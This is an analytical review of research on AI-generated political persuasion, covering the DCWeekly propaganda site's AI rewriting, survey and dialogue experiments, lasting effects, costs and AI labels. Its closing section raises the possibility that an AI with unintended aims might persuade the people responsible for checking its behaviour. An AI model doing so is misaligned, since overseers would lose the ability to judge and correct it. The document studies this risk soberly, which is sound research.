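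Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the site's busier months. A comparison with the two slow months just before the change would have made the growth look larger. Most of the extra articles were rewritten news, which probably served to make the site look genuine. The fabricated stories the site existed to spread, many of them about corruption in Ukraine, were a small part of the total.

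This history bears on another of Stafford's doubts, whether the effort of writing text is what limits propaganda. DCWeekly already had plenty of text with almost no effort, because it copied other people's. AI let the operators disguise where stories came from and add their own slant to mainstream reporting. People who worry about AI propaganda usually have a different gain in mind, the time it saves writers.

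Wack and colleagues also report that the articles covered more topics. Their measure of topic diversity rose 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45, though they describe this as almost double. They calculated it for each article and averaged the results, so it mainly reflects how many topics a typical article mixes together. A site could publish on many more subjects without changing this number if each article kept to one.

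### The survey of DCWeekly's readers-to-be

Wack and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 880 American adults to test whether the larger output had made the site less persuasive. They drew ten articles at random from each period, all related to the war in Ukraine, so that the change in topics would not distort the result. The researchers read each finished article and agreed on its thesis, which avoids giving the model the survey question in advance. After reading, respondents said how far they agreed "with the author of the piece" on that thesis.

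Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. Those from before the switch were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wack and colleagues plot this result without giving its size in the text. They say that persuasiveness was maintained, though the result doesn't rule out a small loss.

Ratings of the website's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1 point out of 100 (P = 0.513). That P-value implies a confidence interval of roughly 3.6 points on either side, so the switch to AI probably did not change the site's credibility much.

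Wack and colleagues present the survey as real-world support for the findings of Goldstein and colleagues. The articles came from a real campaign, but the readers were paid participants on the survey platform Prolific who answered straight after reading. Stafford's objection to the earlier study applies here too, perhaps more strongly, since the question included a reminder of the author's view. The AI's task also differed, since Goldstein and colleagues had GPT-3 build an article around a single claim, while DCWeekly mostly used the model to rework complete stories by human journalists.

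### What else changed at DCWeekly

Comparing one site before and after a date cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes around that time. This site changed its sources on the same day it switched from copying articles to rewriting them with AI. Survey readers who compared the two periods were therefore comparing copied text from RT and The Gateway Pundit with AI versions of stories from Fox News and Russian state media. If the new sources were more credible, they could have hidden a loss of quality caused by the rewriting.

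The operators may also have been putting more effort into the site. Output fell sharply in August 2023, for reasons outsiders don't know. Linvill and Warren traced twelve fabricated stories through DCWeekly, the first of which appeared on 31 August, three weeks before the AI rewrites began. The site seems to have taken on a new role at about that time. New staff or money could have helped the software raise output, or the money could have paid for the software.

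News events also complicate the comparison. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, less than three weeks into the AI period, and the site's coverage of international news, guns and crime rose. Wack and colleagues adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine and still found more coverage of guns and crime, but this adjustment cannot show whether the model, the new sources or the operators' preferences caused the increase.

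Some articles from before the September cutoff may contain AI text, and some later ones may contain very little. Linvill and Warren found signs that the site had used AI to translate at least one article in May 2023, and the site continued to publish pieces by pro-Russian writers after September.

Wack and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out other internal changes. Their evidence that AI helped increase output is still fairly strong, because the leaked instructions show the model was used to rewrite stories and score them for importance, and output began rising as soon as those instructions appeared. The exact size of the increase is less certain. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, quotes Wack calling the results "contingent" on this one campaign.

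Researchers could better separate the causes by following several sites that adopted AI at different times, or by comparing DCWeekly with a similar site that never adopted it. They now have more material for this work. For example, *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) reports direct evidence of LLM-assisted writing in French articles from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spreads fabricated news through a network of imitation news sites.

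## From survey results to a judgement of risk

Whether a text that changes survey answers harms politics depends on who uses it and for what purpose, how many people read it, and how long the effect lasts. Neither early experiment measured these things, so both teams went beyond their data when they judged the risk.

### The Stanford team's judgement

When the Stanford preprint appeared in early 2023, Bai told Stanford HAI that the findings warranted "immediate consideration of regulations" on political uses of AI, and Willer urged policymakers to get ahead of the problem. In the more guarded 2025 journal article, Bai and colleagues still want policymakers to feel some urgency, but they find it hard to recommend any policy with confidence because how people will use the technology, and which uses will do harm, is unclear.

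They describe three kinds of use. AI could help citizens who struggle to put their views in writing. Campaign staff could produce the same speeches and canvassing scripts faster, which would change little. The harmful use is a small group posing as thousands of people in comment sections, text messages and letters to newspapers. Fake letters from constituents could also mislead politicians about what voters want. This last harm doesn't require anyone to change their mind about a policy, so a persuasion experiment can't measure it.

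They list possible responses, including mandatory disclosure of AI-written political content, digital watermarks, detection software, models that refuse questionable requests, and teaching people about AI. They tested none of these and call for research on whether the measures would work.

### What the teams chose not to test

For ethical reasons, Bai and colleagues did not test misinformation. They used no deception, and their participants gave informed consent and read arguments for ordinary policies. The team thinks it very likely that language models can also write persuasive falsehoods, and cites the propaganda experiment as support.

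Goldstein and colleagues could not avoid falsehoods, because real propaganda contains them. They managed the risk by warning respondents afterwards and going through extra ethics review. Since the Stanford team tested no misinformation, the early evidence on false or misleading claims comes only from the propaganda topics.

Later researchers also withheld data. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* makes 24 example conversations public and keeps the rest private, partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a more persuasive model. This caution is reasonable, but it makes the work harder for outsiders to check.

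### The lower-bound argument

In their journal article, Goldstein and colleagues argue that their estimates may be a lower bound on how persuasive AI can be relative to human propagandists, because newer models should write at least as well as GPT-3 and a propagandist could use AI to show people many articles instead of one. They add that varied wording would make a campaign harder to detect, and that money saved on writing could pay for fake accounts and websites.

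Seven months later, in their policy brief, Goldstein and colleagues wrote that the experiment "likely underestimates" the persuasive potential of language models. The wording is firmer, but the two reasons are the same. The second is also weaker as a claim about AI relative to people. Reading ten articles may well move someone further than reading one, but that would also be true if people wrote them, and the difference with AI is the cost of producing them.

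Other features of the experiment probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary life. Respondents were taking a paid survey, many of them were unfamiliar with the topics, and they answered the questions straight after reading the articles. Stafford doubted that their agreement was belief at all. The estimate may therefore understate how persuasive a modern model's articles would be in a survey, and overstate the effect of an article read on a website.

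Goldstein made a similar distinction the day after the paper came out, in comments to the news site The Debrief. Although the article was headlined *AI Propaganda is Dangerously Persuasive and Could Be Used in Covert Operations* (Hanks, 2024), it quotes Goldstein warning that a campaign isn't effective just because it uses AI. He said an AI-written news site has limited impact if nobody visits it, as do fake accounts that gain no following. He thought the effect on US national security was still undetermined and would depend partly on countermeasures.

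In a separate Stanford HAI article in May 2024, Tomz cautioned that opinions on candidates might move less, but pointed out that small effects can decide close elections. They can do so only if enough voters see the message. If a text moves its readers by 3 points and 1% of voters read it, average opinion moves by 0.03 points. Tomz was more worried about fake audio and video, which the experiment didn't cover.

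Because of this concern with audience, the propaganda team's main proposal is research on detecting the fake accounts and websites that deliver propaganda, which works whether a person or a model wrote the text. Goldstein has since put more weight on how campaigns combine channels. In the McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, he says that propagandists removed from one platform move to another, so policymakers need to consider the whole system. He also notes that some state propaganda aims to make people disengage from a topic, an effect that a survey question about agreement would not measure.

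### Better models

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much more persuasive a single message is when a larger model writes it. In spring 2024 the researchers had 24 models write messages about ten US policy issues, and ran a survey experiment with 25,982 American adults. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers assumed that the two largest, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had at least 300 billion. They gave the other 22 models the same final training to help isolate the effect of size.

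Larger models were more persuasive, but each further gain required a much larger model. In the main analysis, a tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points on a 0–100 scale. Another curve fitted the data somewhat better and flattened more sharply, implying that going from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters would add less than 1 point. That forecast is uncertain because it extends the curve well beyond the tested models. A third curve, which fitted slightly less well, implied a gain of perhaps 5 points.

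The smaller models often wrote messages that were incoherent, off topic or on the wrong side of the issue. After the researchers adjusted for these errors, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness, and the largest models already made no such errors. GPT-3 wrote two propaganda articles that were off message. A newer model would probably avoid this, but the gain would be modest, since dropping those two articles raised average agreement by only about 2 percentage points.

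These results cover single messages from models not trained specifically to persuade. Conversations with newer models have produced larger advantages over human material. In a 2026 comparison of seven such models, Chen and colleagues found that the chatbots had an effect of 20.3 percentage points on the college tuition question, compared with 13.5 points for a human advocate's video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. The video on that topic failed to display, so the team used a comparison figure of 5.9 points, adapted from an earlier experiment. In a second round with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8.

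Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive and that this may threaten democratic societies. They base this partly on a contrast with older models. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had found Claude 3.5 and 3.7 about as persuasive as human videos.

However, the older and newer chatbots also differed in how much they wrote and what instructions they received. In a typical conversation, the older chatbots wrote between 258 and 281 words, and the newer ones between 614 and 757. The older chatbots had detailed guidance on building rapport and using simple language, while half of the newer conversations used a plain request to persuade. A fairer test of progress would give old and new models the same instructions and length limit.

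### Live conversation

Conversation does not always make AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages customised to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But AI has an advantage over human persuaders in conversation that it lacks in a single article.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text, typically for 14 minutes, with either an AI or a human persuader. On a 0–100 scale, AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than lay people did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise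 against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

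A real campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down, so this finding doesn't make the risk smaller, but it does suggest that the AI's advantage would depend on the format. Someone who has agreed to a long chat may read 300-word replies, but someone answering a text message may not. Speed also matters less in a single article, because readers don't wait while the author writes. This may help explain why the early experiments found AI and human texts so close.

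The researchers think the advantage comes from the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups they compared, more claims were associated with more persuasion, about as strongly for inaccurate claims as for accurate ones. People were also poor at telling when their partner had said something false. These findings support the Stanford team's worry about misinformation, although the researchers did not ask the AI to lie.

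The explanation is unsettled. Restricting the AI changed the length, speed and content of its messages together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of claims. In their 2026 comparison, Chen and colleagues found almost no link between a chatbot's use of sources and numbers and its persuasive effect. Telling chatbots to rely on information did not make them more persuasive overall either.

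### Lasting effects and actions

Both early experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read the text. The 2025 experiments by Chen, Kalla and colleagues included a follow-up after five weeks. On the question about college tuition, the chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained at the follow-up.

The dialogue researchers waited longer to follow up, and 2,782 of their participants answered the policy questions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations.

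| | Straight after | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

Only the AI's remaining effect was clearly above zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. They argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as a demand effect. That argument is sound for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it leaves open whether the other 11 points were real changes of mind that faded or answers people never held firmly.

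If the effect of the Stanford messages had faded at the same rate, a 3-point effect would have fallen to about 0.4 points. This is only an illustration, since the effect of a short text may fade faster or slower than that of a conversation. Fading matters less when a campaign reaches people just before they vote.

The same team tested whether AI could change what people do as well as what they think. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Giving away part of a small bonus is a real action, but it is much easier than changing a vote.

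### Reaching an audience

Survey experiments pay people to read messages, which a campaign usually can't do on a large scale. In their 2025 framework, Chen and colleagues therefore divide persuasion into two steps. People must first receive a message and then accept it. They estimated what both steps would cost with chatbots and with video advertisements.

| | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
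|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Facebook-style ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a survey platform | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Each final figure is the cost of a contact divided by the chance that it persuades someone. For the first chatbot method, this is $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74.

The chatbots look cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues cut the advertisement's effect to 1% of what the survey found but did not reduce the chatbots' effect at all. The 1% was the lowest answer from 12 experts asked how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in the real world. With the median answer, 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two differently, and the comparison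 gives little reason to think chatbots are cheaper.

Finding enough people to talk to a chatbot was also difficult. When the team offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, but the survey platform had only about 110,000 active American users. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat through mass persuasion than existing methods, though they expected this could change.

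Articles and short messages may spread more easily than conversations because nobody has to agree to take part. Wack and colleagues showed that AI helped DCWeekly publish more, but publishing more does not necessarily bring in more readers. The lower-bound argument relies on repeated exposure, which requires the same people to see article after article. The propaganda experiment did not test whether this happens.

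### Labels

The Stanford team proposed mandatory disclosure, among other measures, and Willer later helped to test it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o on one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed a third group no label.

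Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, but it did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded them. Support rose by 9.7 points on average across the three groups. The AI label changed the effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so a label could still reduce persuasion, but probably by less than a fifth.

The researchers chose policies that few people had firm views on, and the word "expert" in the label may have made the AI sound more trustworthy. A plainer label on a more familiar issue might have a different effect. Labels can also serve other purposes, such as letting people decide what to read.

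For covert propaganda, disclosing the sponsor may matter more than disclosing AI authorship. A reader of an article about Syrian medical supplies might care more that a foreign state paid for it than that an AI wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues did not test a label naming the sponsor, and a covert campaign would be unlikely to add one voluntarily.

### People's aims and an AI's own aims

In both early studies, people decided what the AI should argue, so the studies modelled the risk that a campaign or government uses AI as a tool. Limits on access, rules for campaigns and the removal of fake accounts all address that risk.

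*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility that the companies that build the models could also tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Chen and colleagues (2026) worry that malicious actors could gain control of AI systems that people already consult about politics. Either group could reach a large audience without paying for each conversation, which would remove much of the cost in the 2025 framework.

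The dialogue paper also mentions the danger that an AI with aims its developers did not intend could use persuasion to pursue those aims. It might, for instance, try to influence the people responsible for checking its behaviour. The experiments did not test whether an AI would try to persuade anyone for its own reasons, because the researchers told it which position to defend. They measured only how well it could persuade when asked. The participants were also members of the public discussing policy or charity, whereas an auditor would have other evidence about the system and a reason to distrust what it wrote. Testing this danger would require experiments in which nobody tells the AI to persuade and the people it talks to are trying to judge whether it is safe.
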